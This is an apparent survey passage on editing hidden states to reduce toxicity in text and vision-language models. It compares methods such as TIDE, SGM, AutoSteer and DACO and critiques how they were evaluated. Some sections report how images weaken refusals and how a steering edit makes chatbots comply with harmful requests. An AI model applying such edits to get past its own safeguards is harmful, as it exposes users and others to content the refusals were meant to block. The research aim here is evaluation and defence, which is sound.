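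Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity of the continuation that the model writes from them. No gradient of Φ is available, because Perspective supplies the score and returns only a number. TIDE estimates one by adding random noise Uᵢ, scaled by a small number μ, to the embeddings N times:

g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X))/μ]·Uᵢ

If the original continuation scores 0.80 and noise with μ = 0.1 raises the score to 0.85, that Uᵢ gets a weight of 0.5, and the update moves the embeddings away from it. TIDE scales g to length 1, takes a step against it, and repeats the process until the toxicity score falls below 0.5. A limit on cosine similarity keeps the embeddings close to those of the original prompt. The edited vectors still decode to the original words.

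Saglam and Kalogerias call this a black-box method because it doesn't use the model's weights or intermediate activations. But it requires feeding altered embeddings into the model, which a text-only interface doesn't allow.

The test used GPT-2 Large on the challenge subset, sampling three continuations per prompt with very little randomness. RAD (reward-augmented decoding) adjusts token probabilities with a reward model. Its row shows the setting with perplexity closest to TIDE's.

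| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| Toxification reversal | 0.334 | 32.1% | 6.63 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| RAD | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

The 0.3% is less impressive than it looks because TIDE retries until Perspective scores its output below 0.5, the same threshold that toxicity probability uses. Expected maximum toxicity is a more informative comparison, though TIDE also has an advantage there, since none of the other methods could use Perspective's scores.

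TIDE avoids training by generating extra continuations for each prompt, which makes it slow. With N = 8, each iteration requires nine continuations, and GPT-2 Large needed 3.17 iterations on average, so TIDE generated about 29 continuations for each one it returned. On Llama-3.1-8B, TIDE took 9.0 seconds per prompt to generate 20 tokens, compared with 1.0 second for RAD, although half of TIDE's prompts finished within 3.3 seconds.

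When sampling is more random, TIDE averages eight continuations per measurement, or about 160 per prompt on GPT-2 Large. Saglam and Kalogerias didn't include the obvious baseline of generating 160 unedited continuations and keeping the least toxic one, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the gradient estimate and how much from repeated attempts.

### When the score and the judge share a blind spot

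An edit guided by a learned toxicity score lowers whatever that score measures. If the classifier used to evaluate the result makes the same mistakes as the score, the evaluation will overstate the benefit.

| Continuation | Classifier's score | Readers' rating | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% | 0% |
| Insinuation | 0.1 | 0.7 | 20% | 29% |
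| Harmless remark | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 71% |

The edit removes the insult and leaves the ratio of insinuations to harmless remarks unchanged, so both become more common. Average toxicity falls by 71% when measured by the classifier but by only 41% when rated by readers. If the classifier scored insinuations slightly better than harmless remarks, editing to improve the score would make insinuations even more common.

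ARGRE is exposed to this problem because its calibration data and its evaluation both depend on classifiers trained on labelled online comments. One classifier steered PPLM as it generated the toxic half of the calibration pairs, and another, Detoxify, scored the results. Veiled hostility that neither classifier detects would be missing from the direction d, the score θ and the reported toxicity. Given how Detoxify treats profanity, an edit toward encyclopaedic prose could also score well just by making the model swear less.

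Saglam and Kalogerias optimised TIDE's continuations against Perspective and then rescored them with Detoxify, which gives a small test of how much the results depend on the classifier. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's lead over RAD at similar perplexity shrank from 25% to 6% (0.114 against 0.121), so some of the apparent gain was evidently specific to Perspective. On Qwen3-4B, the lead remained large, at 0.091 against 0.237. The test can't reveal errors common to both classifiers.

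A judge that works differently from the learned score is more likely to catch problems the score misses. GPT-4's ratings showed the decline in Re-Control's answers, and Kong and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate answers to a set of harmful questions because they expected their reward model to be inaccurate outside its training data. Blind human ratings would be even stronger evidence, particularly for insinuation.

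Another approach is to limit the edit. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) introduces MISVO, which optimises changes to the last hidden state for a reward on the finished response and explicitly penalises changes to the model's output distribution. The same paper describes BRT-Align, which uses a learned safety value function to decide when to intervene. These limits leave less room for over-optimisation, but they don't correct a score that rates insinuation as harmless.

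## Editing models that read images as well as text

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Most contain an ordinary language model, so developers can edit their hidden states in the same ways. But adding an image changes those states, and a model that refuses a harmful request in text alone may answer it when a picture is included.

### How an image reaches the language model

The usual design, as Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, describe it, has three parts.

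1. An image encoder f_V, a separate neural network, turns the picture I into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch of the picture.
2. A connector C converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for tokens.
3. The language model reads the image vectors followed by the vectors for the words of the prompt, and writes its answer.

If C(f_V(I)) gives N vectors and the prompt has M tokens, the language model computes its first word from the sequence

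h₁, …, h_N, h_{N+1}, …, h_{N+M}

where the first N vectors come from the picture. From there on, the layers treat both kinds of vector alike, so attention can carry information from patches to words. In LLaVA-1.5, the most common test model in this research, the image encoder is CLIP, the connector is a small network, and the language model is the chatbot Vicuna.

Chameleon, a model from Meta, instead converts images into tokens and feeds them, together with the text tokens, into a single transformer.

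### How an image weakens safety training

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests using only text, before they connect it to an image encoder. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested whether these refusals survive the addition of an image. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests that come with harmless pictures but make sense without them. A Llama model judged the responses. The last two rows of the table show the effect of the researchers' own edit, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation).

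| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 1.9% unsafe | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Request and a caption of the picture | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and the picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request and the picture, CMRM with one direction | 5.4% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Request and the picture, CMRM for each request | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

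Adding a blank image weakens refusal about as much as adding a real picture, so the picture's content can't be the main cause. The models can still refuse, since they refuse nearly all requests that come without an image.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the image moves the hidden states away from the region where the language model learned to refuse. When they reduced the last-layer states to two dimensions, inputs with an image and inputs without one formed separate clusters. This is weak evidence on its own, since adding image vectors would change the hidden states of any model. Better evidence comes from CMRM, which reverses the shift. If x is the request, the edit is

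h′ = h(x, picture) − α·(h(x, blank) − h(x))

The bracket contains the change that a meaningless image causes, so subtracting it should leave what the real picture contributes. One version computes this difference for each request, which takes extra runs of the model. The other uses a single direction computed from many requests. (The final formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would move the states further from the text-only ones, so it is probably a misprint.)

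The edit brought the unsafe rates close to those for text alone. It worked best at α = 1, while α = 2 pushed the states past the text-only cluster and damaged the answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1% with the version that computes a difference for each request. A direction computed from VLSafe also lowered the model's unsafe rate on a separate set of attack prompts from 21.5% to 6.1%, so the shift isn't specific to one dataset.

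The damage from an image varies a lot between tests. On those attack prompts, the picture raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate only from 12.7% to 21.5%. In *VLM-GUARD*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model 100 harmful requests from another collection, and a blank image raised the share of successful attacks from 15% to 34%. Both papers have the same first author and test only models that use Vicuna, so they don't show how large the effect is in other model families.

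VLM-Guard, the edit in the 2025 paper, compares the hidden states for 64 harmful and 64 harmless written requests and uses an SVD to find the subspace in which they differ most. Let P be the projection onto that subspace. When a hidden state h falls on the harmful side of the first direction, VLM-Guard replaces it with h + αPh. This removes Ph only when α = −1, although the paper calls it a projection that removes Ph. A positive α strengthens Ph, so the later layers process the request as more harmful, which fits the stated aim of making refusals more likely.

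VLM-Guard reduced the success rate of attacks that included a blank image from 34% to 6%. On 100 requests that can't be understood without their picture, the rate fell from 72% to 6%. The perplexity of the answers rose only slightly, from 12.3 to 13.1 on those 100 requests. But a fluent refusal would also have low perplexity, so this doesn't show whether the edited model can still answer questions about pictures.

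### What the benchmarks measure

MM-SafetyBench, from 2024, mainly measures compliance with harmful requests, so a rude refusal would probably count as safe. It has 1,680 questions in 13 categories, including illegal activity, hate speech and financial advice. Each question comes with three images: a generated picture, an image of written words, and a combination of the two. The harmful part of the request is in the image, and the accompanying text can be harmless.

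MM-Vet measures a model's ability, not its toxicity. Its open-ended questions require a combination of skills, such as recognising objects and reading text in a picture. Researchers run it before and after an edit to see how much of that ability the model keeps.

MM-TOXIC-QA is about toxic wording. Wang, AprilPyone and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, built it as follows.

1. They took images from MM-SafetyBench and BeaverTails-V, another safety dataset, and kept those that GPT-4 rated as strongly toxic.
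2. They discarded the original questions and had several models describe each image in abusive language.
3. GPT-4 rewrote each toxic answer as a harmless one with similar content, which gave 2,163 contrast pairs. People helped check the labels.

Wang and colleagues use these pairs as calibration data for their edit, SGM (Safety Glasses for Multimodal models). They test it on held-out images from MM-SafetyBench, but instead of using the benchmark's questions, they prompt the model for an abusive description. GPT-4 labels each answer as safe or unsafe, and a person checks the label. The harmful rate therefore mostly measures how often the model writes toxic text on request. Other papers use MM-SafetyBench's own questions, so their rates aren't comparable with SGM's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests concentrate on toxic language.

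### SGM: AurA's rule on image-text data

SGM uses AurA's rule, which multiplies a neuron by 2(1 − AUROC), but Wang and colleagues compute the AUROC from image-text data and tune the threshold above which the rule applies. A neuron's peak activation now covers the image as well as the text:

z = max over patches p and tokens t of h(p, t)

where h(p, t) is the neuron's activation. Wang and colleagues say that the edit acts on "post-fusion" layers, meaning those that process image and text together. In LLaVA-1.5 these are simply the MLP layers of Vicuna. A text-only edit could therefore change the same neurons, and SGM differs only in how much it damps each one.

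In an earlier version of the paper, more than 72% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5. Wang and colleagues contrast this with AurA's text models, where the share is generally below half, and suggest that images may make the hidden states more prone to harmful content. Text length, which can also distort AurA's scores, is a simpler explanation. If the toxic answers were longer than GPT-4's rewrites, most neurons would score above 0.5 regardless of the image's effect.

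The best threshold in that version was 0.4, which means SGM slightly amplifies some neurons. For example, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.45 gets a factor of 2(1 − 0.45) = 1.1. Such neurons peak higher on harmless examples, so amplifying them might help, but then SGM does more than suppress toxic neurons.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5-7B

In the current version of the paper, SGM lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's average rate of harmful output from 45.0% to 4.5%, and the edited model refuses only 0.2% of the prompts. With ECSO (Eyes Closed, Safety On), which doesn't edit hidden states, the model refuses 40.7%. ECSO has the model check its own answer. If the model labels the answer unsafe, it describes the image in words and answers again from the description alone, which restores the refusals it learned from text.

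Whether a low refusal rate is good depends on the request. When someone asks for an abusive description of a photograph, a neutral description is more useful than a refusal. With SGM, the model described a caged puppy as being in a "difficult situation" instead of swearing, and the swearing returned when the researchers switched the edit off. A request for help with fraud has no similar harmless answer, so a refusal would be right.

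The test set is small, with 313 items in 13 categories. The published percentages are consistent with twelve categories of 25 items and one of 13. If 14 of 313 answers are harmful (4.5%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 7.4%. For the unedited model's 45.0%, it runs from about 40% to 51%. The improvement is far larger than chance could explain, but a difference of two or three points between methods could easily be due to chance. Testing each item with several kinds of image would narrow the intervals somewhat, but less than adding the same number of new items would.

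Results for single categories are much less certain. In a category of 25 items, one answer changes the rate by 4 points, and even a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. With 13 items, the true rate could be as high as 21%.

The earlier version of the paper credited SGM with a larger improvement, from 48.2% to 2.5%, but its detailed results contradict this. The table gives the harmful rates from that version for the three kinds of image, along with averages calculated from them. InferAligner is a 2024 editing method that adds to the hidden states a safety direction taken from a second model with better safety training. SGM★ combines SGM with ECSO.

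| Method | Picture | Written words | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 59.0% | 34.7% | 50.9% | 48.2% |
| InferAligner | 47.2% | 14.8% | 36.9% | 33.0% |
| ECSO | 27.5% | 22.6% | 22.5% | 24.2% |
| SGM | 10.2% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| SGM★ | 2.5% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% figure is for the combination, while SGM alone reached 7.5%. SGM also did poorly in one category, sexual content, where 51.5% of answers to pictures were still harmful after the edit, down from 67.0%. ECSO reached 36.4% in that category.

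The ranking of the methods also depended on which copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B the researchers used. All the figures above come from one published copy. On the other, with images that combine a picture and words, the harmful rate was 39.8% without an edit, 8.2% with SGM and 5.8% with ECSO. ECSO's rate was almost four times as high on the first copy, so its weak results in the main comparison may partly reflect the choice of copy.

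SGM lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score from 25.1 to 23.4, and ECSO lowered it to 24.4. Under SGM, the score for reading text in pictures fell most, from 18.6 to 15.7. Three people rated the fluency of 50 answers at 6.9 out of 10 with SGM and 7.2 without it.

### An edit learned from text alone

If toxic pictures and toxic text activate the same neurons, calibrating the edit on text alone might be enough. This would save a lot of work, since good image-text data on toxicity are scarce. Wang and colleagues learned an edit from text and tested it on image-text prompts.

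| | Edit learned from text | SGM |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate | 6% | 6% |
| Answers shorter than 50 tokens | 161 of 313 | 3 of 313 |
| Share of MM-Vet score kept | 78.7% | 92.9% |

The two edits do equally well on harmful rate alone. Much of what the text-only edit suppresses therefore also matters when an image is present. But the text-only edit cut half the answers short, even though the prompts allowed up to 300 words, and lowered the model's MM-Vet score by about a fifth. Very short answers leave little room for abuse, which probably explains part of the text-only edit's low harmful rate.

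The harmful rates are equal, so we can compare the side effects directly. The comparison suggests that toxicity learned from text carries over to images, but that the text-only edit also weakens neurons the model needs for describing pictures. These neurons have no picture to respond to during calibration on text, so their AUROC would partly reflect chance or some other feature of the text, and the edit could weaken them needlessly.

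### SGM on other models

In the current version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also test SGM on LLaVA-1.5-13B, ShareGPT4V-7B and MiniGPT-4. They report that the edit works across the models they tested, though they show the harmful rates for LLaVA-1.5-13B and MiniGPT-4 only in a chart. The earlier version, which had ShareGPT4V-13B in place of MiniGPT-4, gives these MM-Vet scores.

| Model | No edit | ECSO | SGM |
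|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1 | 24.4 | 23.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 32.8 | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| ShareGPT4V-13B | 35.0 | 36.2 | 35.1 |

ShareGPT4V's score did not drop, while LLaVA-1.5-13B's fell by 14%, twice the proportional drop of the 7B model. Four models are too few to establish a trend by size.

The tested systems also appear to use closely related language models. LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V both combine CLIP with Vicuna, and differ mainly in their training captions. The paper doesn't name MiniGPT-4's language model, but lists 32 layers and 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the same as for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5. LLaMA-7B, the Meta model from which Vicuna was made, also has these dimensions, so MiniGPT-4 probably uses Vicuna or a closely related model. SGM's results therefore show that the edit works despite differences in how developers connect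 and train the image side, but provide little evidence about whether it works on a different family of language models.

### Edits that adapt to the request

Several other methods use the input to choose the edit or to decide whether to edit at all. InferAligner does this simply, by acting only when a request looks harmful. However, according to the CMRM paper, a direction learned from text could miss harmful intent that appears only in the picture. ASTRA, a 2025 defence against adversarial images, removes directions associated with such attacks and adapts its edit at each token.

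AutoSteer, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, separates detection from editing.

1. For each layer, compute the hidden-state differences between matched toxic and safe inputs. Choose the layer where these differences are most similar to one another in direction.
2. Train a small network on that layer's hidden states to estimate the probability that an input is toxic.
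3. If the probability exceeds 0.5, change the output vector e of every token to (I + εW)e, where W is a matrix trained to produce a standard refusal and ε sets the strength.

Step 3 is equivalent to replacing the final hidden state h with h + εWᵀh.

The table compares AutoSteer with the same edit left on for every input. ToViLaG+ is a set of toxic texts and images.

| Test | LLaVA-OV-7B: none | Always on | AutoSteer | Chameleon-7B: none | Always on | AutoSteer |
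|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe, attack success | 60.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 67.8% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| ToViLaG+, toxic text | 44.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| ToViLaG+, toxic image | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% | 29.3% | 43.7% |
| ToViLaG+, both | 30.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 56.1% | 9.4% | 14.3% |
| RealWorldQA, accuracy | 61.8% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 6.0% | 5.4% | 6.0% |

On LLaVA-OV, detection slightly reduces safety but preserves accuracy on ordinary visual questions. The weakness of this design is that the edit stays off when detection misses toxic content. This happened often in the toxic-image row for Chameleon, because none of the layers Wu and colleagues tried could reliably identify toxic images. Chameleon's accuracy of 6% on RealWorldQA is too low to judge whether the edit preserves its abilities. The VLSafe results may also overstate the safety gains, since both the detector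 and W were trained on examples from the same dataset.

Parekh and colleagues adapt the steering direction to each request. They argue that a safe answer to a request for help with a crime is a refusal, while a safe answer to a medical question refers the user to a doctor. They pair each calibration request with two endings, one modeling the desired answer and the other the undesired answer, and take the difference in hidden states. These endings aren't available for new requests, so they train a two-layer network to predict the difference from the request's hidden state. During generation, their method, L2S (Learn to Steer), adds the predicted difference to the hidden state at layer 15.

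The test used MM-SafetyBench's own questions, with images that combine a picture and words. The unsafe score is the share of answers that LlamaGuard classifies as unsafe, averaged over several probability thresholds. The referral rate is how often answers to legal, financial and health questions mention a human expert. Another model rated the quality of the answers from 0 to 9.

| Edit | LLaVA-1.5-7B: unsafe | Referrals | Quality | Qwen2-VL-7B: unsafe | Referrals | Quality |
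|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 25.0% | 6.92 | 0.287 | 18.4% | 7.23 |
| Random direction | 0.183 | 22.4% | 6.36 | 0.204 | 1.3% | 7.91 |
| Average of all directions | 0.161 | 32.9% | 6.61 | 0.093 | 40.8% | 7.61 |
| Average refusal direction | 0.089 | 27.6% | 6.42 | 0.046 | 31.6% | 7.62 |
| L2S | 0.082 | 39.5% | 6.56 | 0.058 | 59.2% | 7.78 |

A random direction of the same length lowers the unsafe score by about a third, so part of the benefit of any such edit may come simply from disturbing the hidden states. L2S is slightly safer than a fixed refusal direction on LLaVA and slightly less safe on Qwen2-VL, although Parekh and colleagues state that it outperforms all the other usable methods. Its main advantage is in referrals. The percentages are consistent with a test of 76 answers, in which L2S would lead the average of all directions by five answers on LLaVA and fourteen on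 Qwen2-VL.

### DACO's dictionary of concepts

DACO (Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control), presented at the CVPR 2026 conference, has the most varied set of models. Luo, Yang and colleagues, in *DACO*, start with about 15,000 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database. For each one, they collect captioned pictures that match the concept and others that don't, and take the difference between the mean hidden states. These directions serve as the starting point for training a sparse autoencoder. A larger model rates the concepts as desirable or undesirable for safety, and the program labels each autoencoder feature by its closeness to the desirable or the undesirable group. The edit is

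h′ = h − Σ fⱼdⱼ + γ Σ dₖ

where the first sum runs over the undesirable features and the second over the desirable ones. The first sum depends on the input, because fⱼ is the activation of feature j. The second is the same for every input, so DACO also includes a constant shift. Luo and colleagues tested values of γ from 0.3 to 0.9 and found that higher values made answers safer but reduced accuracy. This range doesn't show how well removing the undesirable features would work without the shift.

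The next table shows the share of responses that Qwen3Guard, an automatic judge, rated safe, with half credit for those it rated controversial. JailBreakV is a set of attack prompts with images, and MMMU is a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The last column is for a constant edit that adds ten desirable directions and subtracts ten undesirable ones.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV | MMMU accuracy | MMMU, constant edit |
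|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% → 98.4% | 54.3% → 84.1% | 54.6% → 52.1% | 44.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.9% → 99.5% | 20.3% → 80.3% | 34.6% → 33.1% | 29.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.9% → 98.7% | 64.9% → 97.0% | 66.3% → 62.0% | 53.2% |

DACO produced safer responses than the constant edit on all three models and lost much less accuracy. It adds about 15% to the time per token, compared with 11% for the constant edit. However, the share of responses rated safe before editing depends heavily on the judge. On MM-SafetyBench, a RoBERTa classifier rated 44.2% of the unedited Qwen2.5-VL's responses as safe, while Qwen3Guard rated 65.2% as safe. After the edit, the two rates were nearly equal, at 99.0% and 98.4%.

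### Utility and needless refusals

The developers of these edits measured lost utility in different ways. The figures below are for the first model in each row.

| Method | What it changes | Models tested | Utility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM | Subtracts the shift caused by an image | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, ShareGPT4V | ScienceQA: 68.0% → 66.1% |
| VLM-Guard | Rescales the part of the state linked to harmful requests | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Perplexity only |
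| SGM | Damps MLP neurons | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, ShareGPT4V, MiniGPT-4 | MM-Vet: 25.1 → 23.4 |
| AutoSteer | Changes output vectors when it detects toxicity | LLaVA-OV-7B, Chameleon-7B | MMMU: 48.4% → 48.4% |
| L2S | Adds a predicted vector at one layer | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B | Rated quality: 6.92 → 6.56 |
| DACO | Removes and adds autoencoder features | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B | MMMU: 54.6% → 52.1% |

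An edit is unlikely to change answers to ordinary visual questions much, so a model can keep its MMMU score and still refuse harmless requests that look risky. Luo and colleagues tested for this with MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests whose pictures or wording resemble something dangerous. The unedited Qwen2.5-VL refused 9% of them. The refusal rate rose to 11% with DACO, 18% with the constant edit, and 22% with a safety instruction in the prompt.

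Edits can also interfere with answers in milder ways that refusal counts don't measure. In one MOSSBench example, the user provides a picture that includes cigarettes and asks for a travel brochure for a family beach. With the constant edit, the model talked about smoking and never wrote the brochure. With DACO, it first warned that smoking is bad for health and the environment, then wrote the brochure.

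## Whether the gains hold across model families

When researchers say that an edit works across model families, they can mean three things. With recipe transfer, the method lowers toxicity on each model after they rerun the calibration and choose settings for that model. With settings transfer, the same settings, such as edit strength and the number of directions, work for every model, though each model still needs its own vectors. With edit transfer, a direction, subspace or learned score computed in one model also works in another.

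If only the recipe transfers, a developer has to calibrate and tune the edit for every new model. The developer can skip the tuning if the settings also transfer, and could skip the calibration too if the edit itself transferred.

Confusing these claims leads to unfair criticism. Beniwal and Singh object that AurA doesn't generalise across architectures unless someone identifies the toxic neurons again in each model. This objection concerns edit transfer and applies equally to their own methods, which select layers afresh for each model. AurA does well on settings transfer because it has almost nothing to tune.

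| Experiment | Settings | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ARGRE (Xiao and colleagues) | Same for all eight models | Settings transfer |
| GLOSS (Duan and colleagues) | Layers and thresholds chosen for each model | Recipe transfer |
| Last-layer projection (Singh and colleagues) | Strength chosen for each model | Recipe transfer |
| The same projection on top of ProFS or EigenShift | Strength of 0.2 for all models | Settings transfer |
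| TRNE (Beniwal and Singh) | Same combinations of strength and number of layers | Settings transfer |

None of these experiments tests edit transfer.

### OPT, Mistral and LLaMA

Xiao and colleagues tested OPT-6.7B (an older Meta model), Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B, which are base models from different families with about 7 billion parameters each. Before editing, they were about equally toxic (45.5%, 42.8% and 43.3%, respectively). The table gives the relative reductions in toxicity, calculated from the paper's results.

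| Method | OPT-6.7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGRE | 87% | 57% | 58% |
| GenARM | 53% | 50% | 45% |
| Re-Control | 22% | 22% | 25% |
| ProFS | 5% | 30% | 35% |

ARGRE had the lowest toxicity on all three models, but its lead varied widely by family. It beat GenARM by 7 points on Mistral and by 35 on OPT. ProFS beat Re-Control on Mistral and LLaMA but lost to it on OPT.

The OPT result also raises ARGRE's headline figure of 62.21%, which is the mean reduction in toxicity across eight models, although the paper introduces it with "up to". The reductions are 62% for GPT-2 Medium, 87% for OPT, 57% and 59% for two versions of Mistral, and 58%, 59%, 58% and 58% for four LLaMA models. Without OPT, the mean is 58.6%, and every other model is within 3 points of that.

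This is good evidence that the same settings work across models, since ARGRE used the same step size and the same number of interpolated states and gradient steps throughout. But the eight models come from only four families, and half of them are LLaMA models. Averaging within each family first, and then across the four families, gives 66%, because OPT then counts for a quarter of the result instead of an eighth.

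ARGRE may work better on OPT, or it may just edit OPT more strongly. The perplexity of the generated text roughly doubled on OPT (from 8.6 to 17.0) and rose by 85% on Mistral and 77% on LLaMA-7B. So the edit seems to have been somewhat stronger on OPT, but perhaps not by enough to explain a toxicity score of only 5.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by just 1% on OPT, compared with 14% on Mistral and 6% on LLaMA-7B.

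ProFS's 5% is easier to interpret. On OPT, ProFS raised the perplexity of generated text from 8.6 to 9.0 and Wikipedia perplexity from 13.8 to 13.9, so it hardly changed the model. On LLaMA-7B, it raised Wikipedia perplexity from 7.1 to 11.5 and lowered average accuracy on the question-answering tests by almost 4 points. Xiao and colleagues ran ProFS at its default settings, although they searched for the best settings for GenARM and Re-Control. The default settings therefore failed to transfer to OPT, where ProFS might have done better with more directions or different layers.

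### Qwen, Llama, Gemma and GPT-J

Duan and colleagues made the best comparison of newer model families, testing GLOSS on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, as well as GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. They used the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts (PTP), which tend to be longer. The table shows relative reductions in toxicity and the relative rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

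| Model | GLOSS: RTP | PTP | Perplexity | ProFS: RTP | PTP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 78% | +7% | 30% | 37% | +18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 75% | +15% | 31% | 72% | +19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 53% | +10% | 46% | 42% | +19% |
| GPT-J-6B | 38% | 38% | +8% | 17% | 32% | +10% |

The gains from GLOSS vary much more across model families than results on the usual benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, suggest. On that benchmark, GLOSS reduces toxicity by 43% to 46% on the three newer models, but on PolygloToxicityPrompts the reductions range from 38% to 78%.

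Tuning may explain part of the contrast. Duan and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model. They edited Qwen3-8B from layer 6 onwards but Gemma-2-9B only from layer 20, and used a looser threshold for selecting toxic directions in GPT-J than in the other three. Their charts for choosing such settings plot toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, and they don't describe a separate set of prompts for tuning. If they adjusted the settings until each model did well on those prompts, similar scores on them would be unsurprising, and the second set of prompts would be the fairer test. The two sets also differ in other ways, so tuning is only a possible explanation.

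GLOSS's advantage over ProFS also varies by model. On Gemma, the two methods leave practically the same toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (0.228 and 0.231), and GLOSS is better mainly because it raises perplexity less. On Qwen3-8B, GLOSS is clearly ahead on every measure in the table. The case for one shared subspace over separate ones for each layer therefore looks stronger on Qwen3-8B than on Gemma.

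DPO training, like hidden-state editing, gives uneven results across models. In the same experiments, DPO with default settings lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by 13% on Qwen3-8B, 36% on Llama-3.1-8B, 31% on Gemma-2-9B and 19% on GPT-J-6B. These reductions vary more than those from GLOSS on the same prompts, but GLOSS's settings were tuned.

The gains from transport methods also vary by family. In the results from Abdullaev and colleagues described earlier, Linear-AcT's relative reduction in toxicity is 60% on LLaMA-3-8B and 48% on Qwen2.5-7B. For CHaRS, the reductions are 74% and 70% with the RoBERTa classifier, but 67% and 52% with the LLaMA judge. So how evenly a method transfers can depend on the judge as well as the prompts.

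### Methods that do poorly on one family

ProFS reduces toxicity less in GPT-J than in most other models, and two teams have found this independently. Duan and colleagues chose the layers and the number of directions themselves and measured a 17% reduction. Singh and colleagues also measured 17%, using edited weights released by ProFS's developers. On Mistral-7B, Singh and colleagues measured a 31% reduction, close to the 30% in ARGRE's paper. This agreement in relative reductions is encouraging because the two papers report different unedited scores for Mistral (50.4% and 42.8%). It also suggests that the weak result on GPT-J is not just due to an unlucky choice of settings.

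EigenShift does even worse on GPT-J. Using the settings from its original paper, Singh and colleagues found that it lowered toxicity by only 12% while nearly doubling Wikipedia perplexity. On Mistral-7B, it lowered toxicity by 31% and raised perplexity by half. The small gain on GPT-J can't be due to too weak a setting, because the edit was evidently strong enough to damage the model.

The last-layer projection from the same paper reduced toxicity by 29% on GPT-J and 38% on Mistral-7B, but the gap probably came from the strength setting, which was 0.3 on GPT-J and 0.5 on Mistral. Singh and colleagues also added the projection to models already edited with other methods, using a strength of 0.2 for both, and neither family had a consistent advantage. On top of ProFS, the projection removed 20% of the remaining toxicity on GPT-J and 15% on Mistral. On top of EigenShift, it removed 14% on GPT-J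 and 18% on Mistral.

An edit can also work equally well in different model families but have different side effects. Abdullaev and colleagues tested edits that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. This isn't a toxicity test, but the edits have the same form as those used for detoxification. One adds a difference of means to the hidden states, and the other removes the part of the hidden states along the direction of that difference. Attack success is the share of 104 harmful requests that the model answered, and ability is the average score on five small tests of knowledge and reasoning.

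| Model | Vector added: attack success | Ability | Direction removed: attack success | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 71.1 → 51.4 | 80% | 71.1 → 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 66.0 → 60.9 | 91% | 66.0 → 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 70.3 → 62.3 | 89% | 70.3 → 70.3 |

Adding the vector worked about equally well on all three models, but it lowered Gemma's ability score by 20 points, compared with 5 for Llama and 8 for Qwen. Removing the direction lowered Gemma's score by only about a point, but the attack was less effective. CHaRS, which adapts the added vector to the input, raised attack success on Gemma to 98% but left its ability score at 52.3. So the damage to Gemma, which a test on Llama alone would have missed, seems to come from adding a vector at all, at least at these strengths.

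Beniwal and Singh found that the best layers to edit can differ greatly between small models. TRNE's gradient comparison selected MLP layers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing these layers lowered the share of outputs that PolyGuard rated unsafe by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. A fixed list of layers taken from one model would have missed all the layers selected in the other.

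Strong edit settings transferred poorly between model families. The ten-layer edit described earlier ruined the writing of both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, but it raised the rate of unsafe output in one model and lowered it in the other.

### Possible causes

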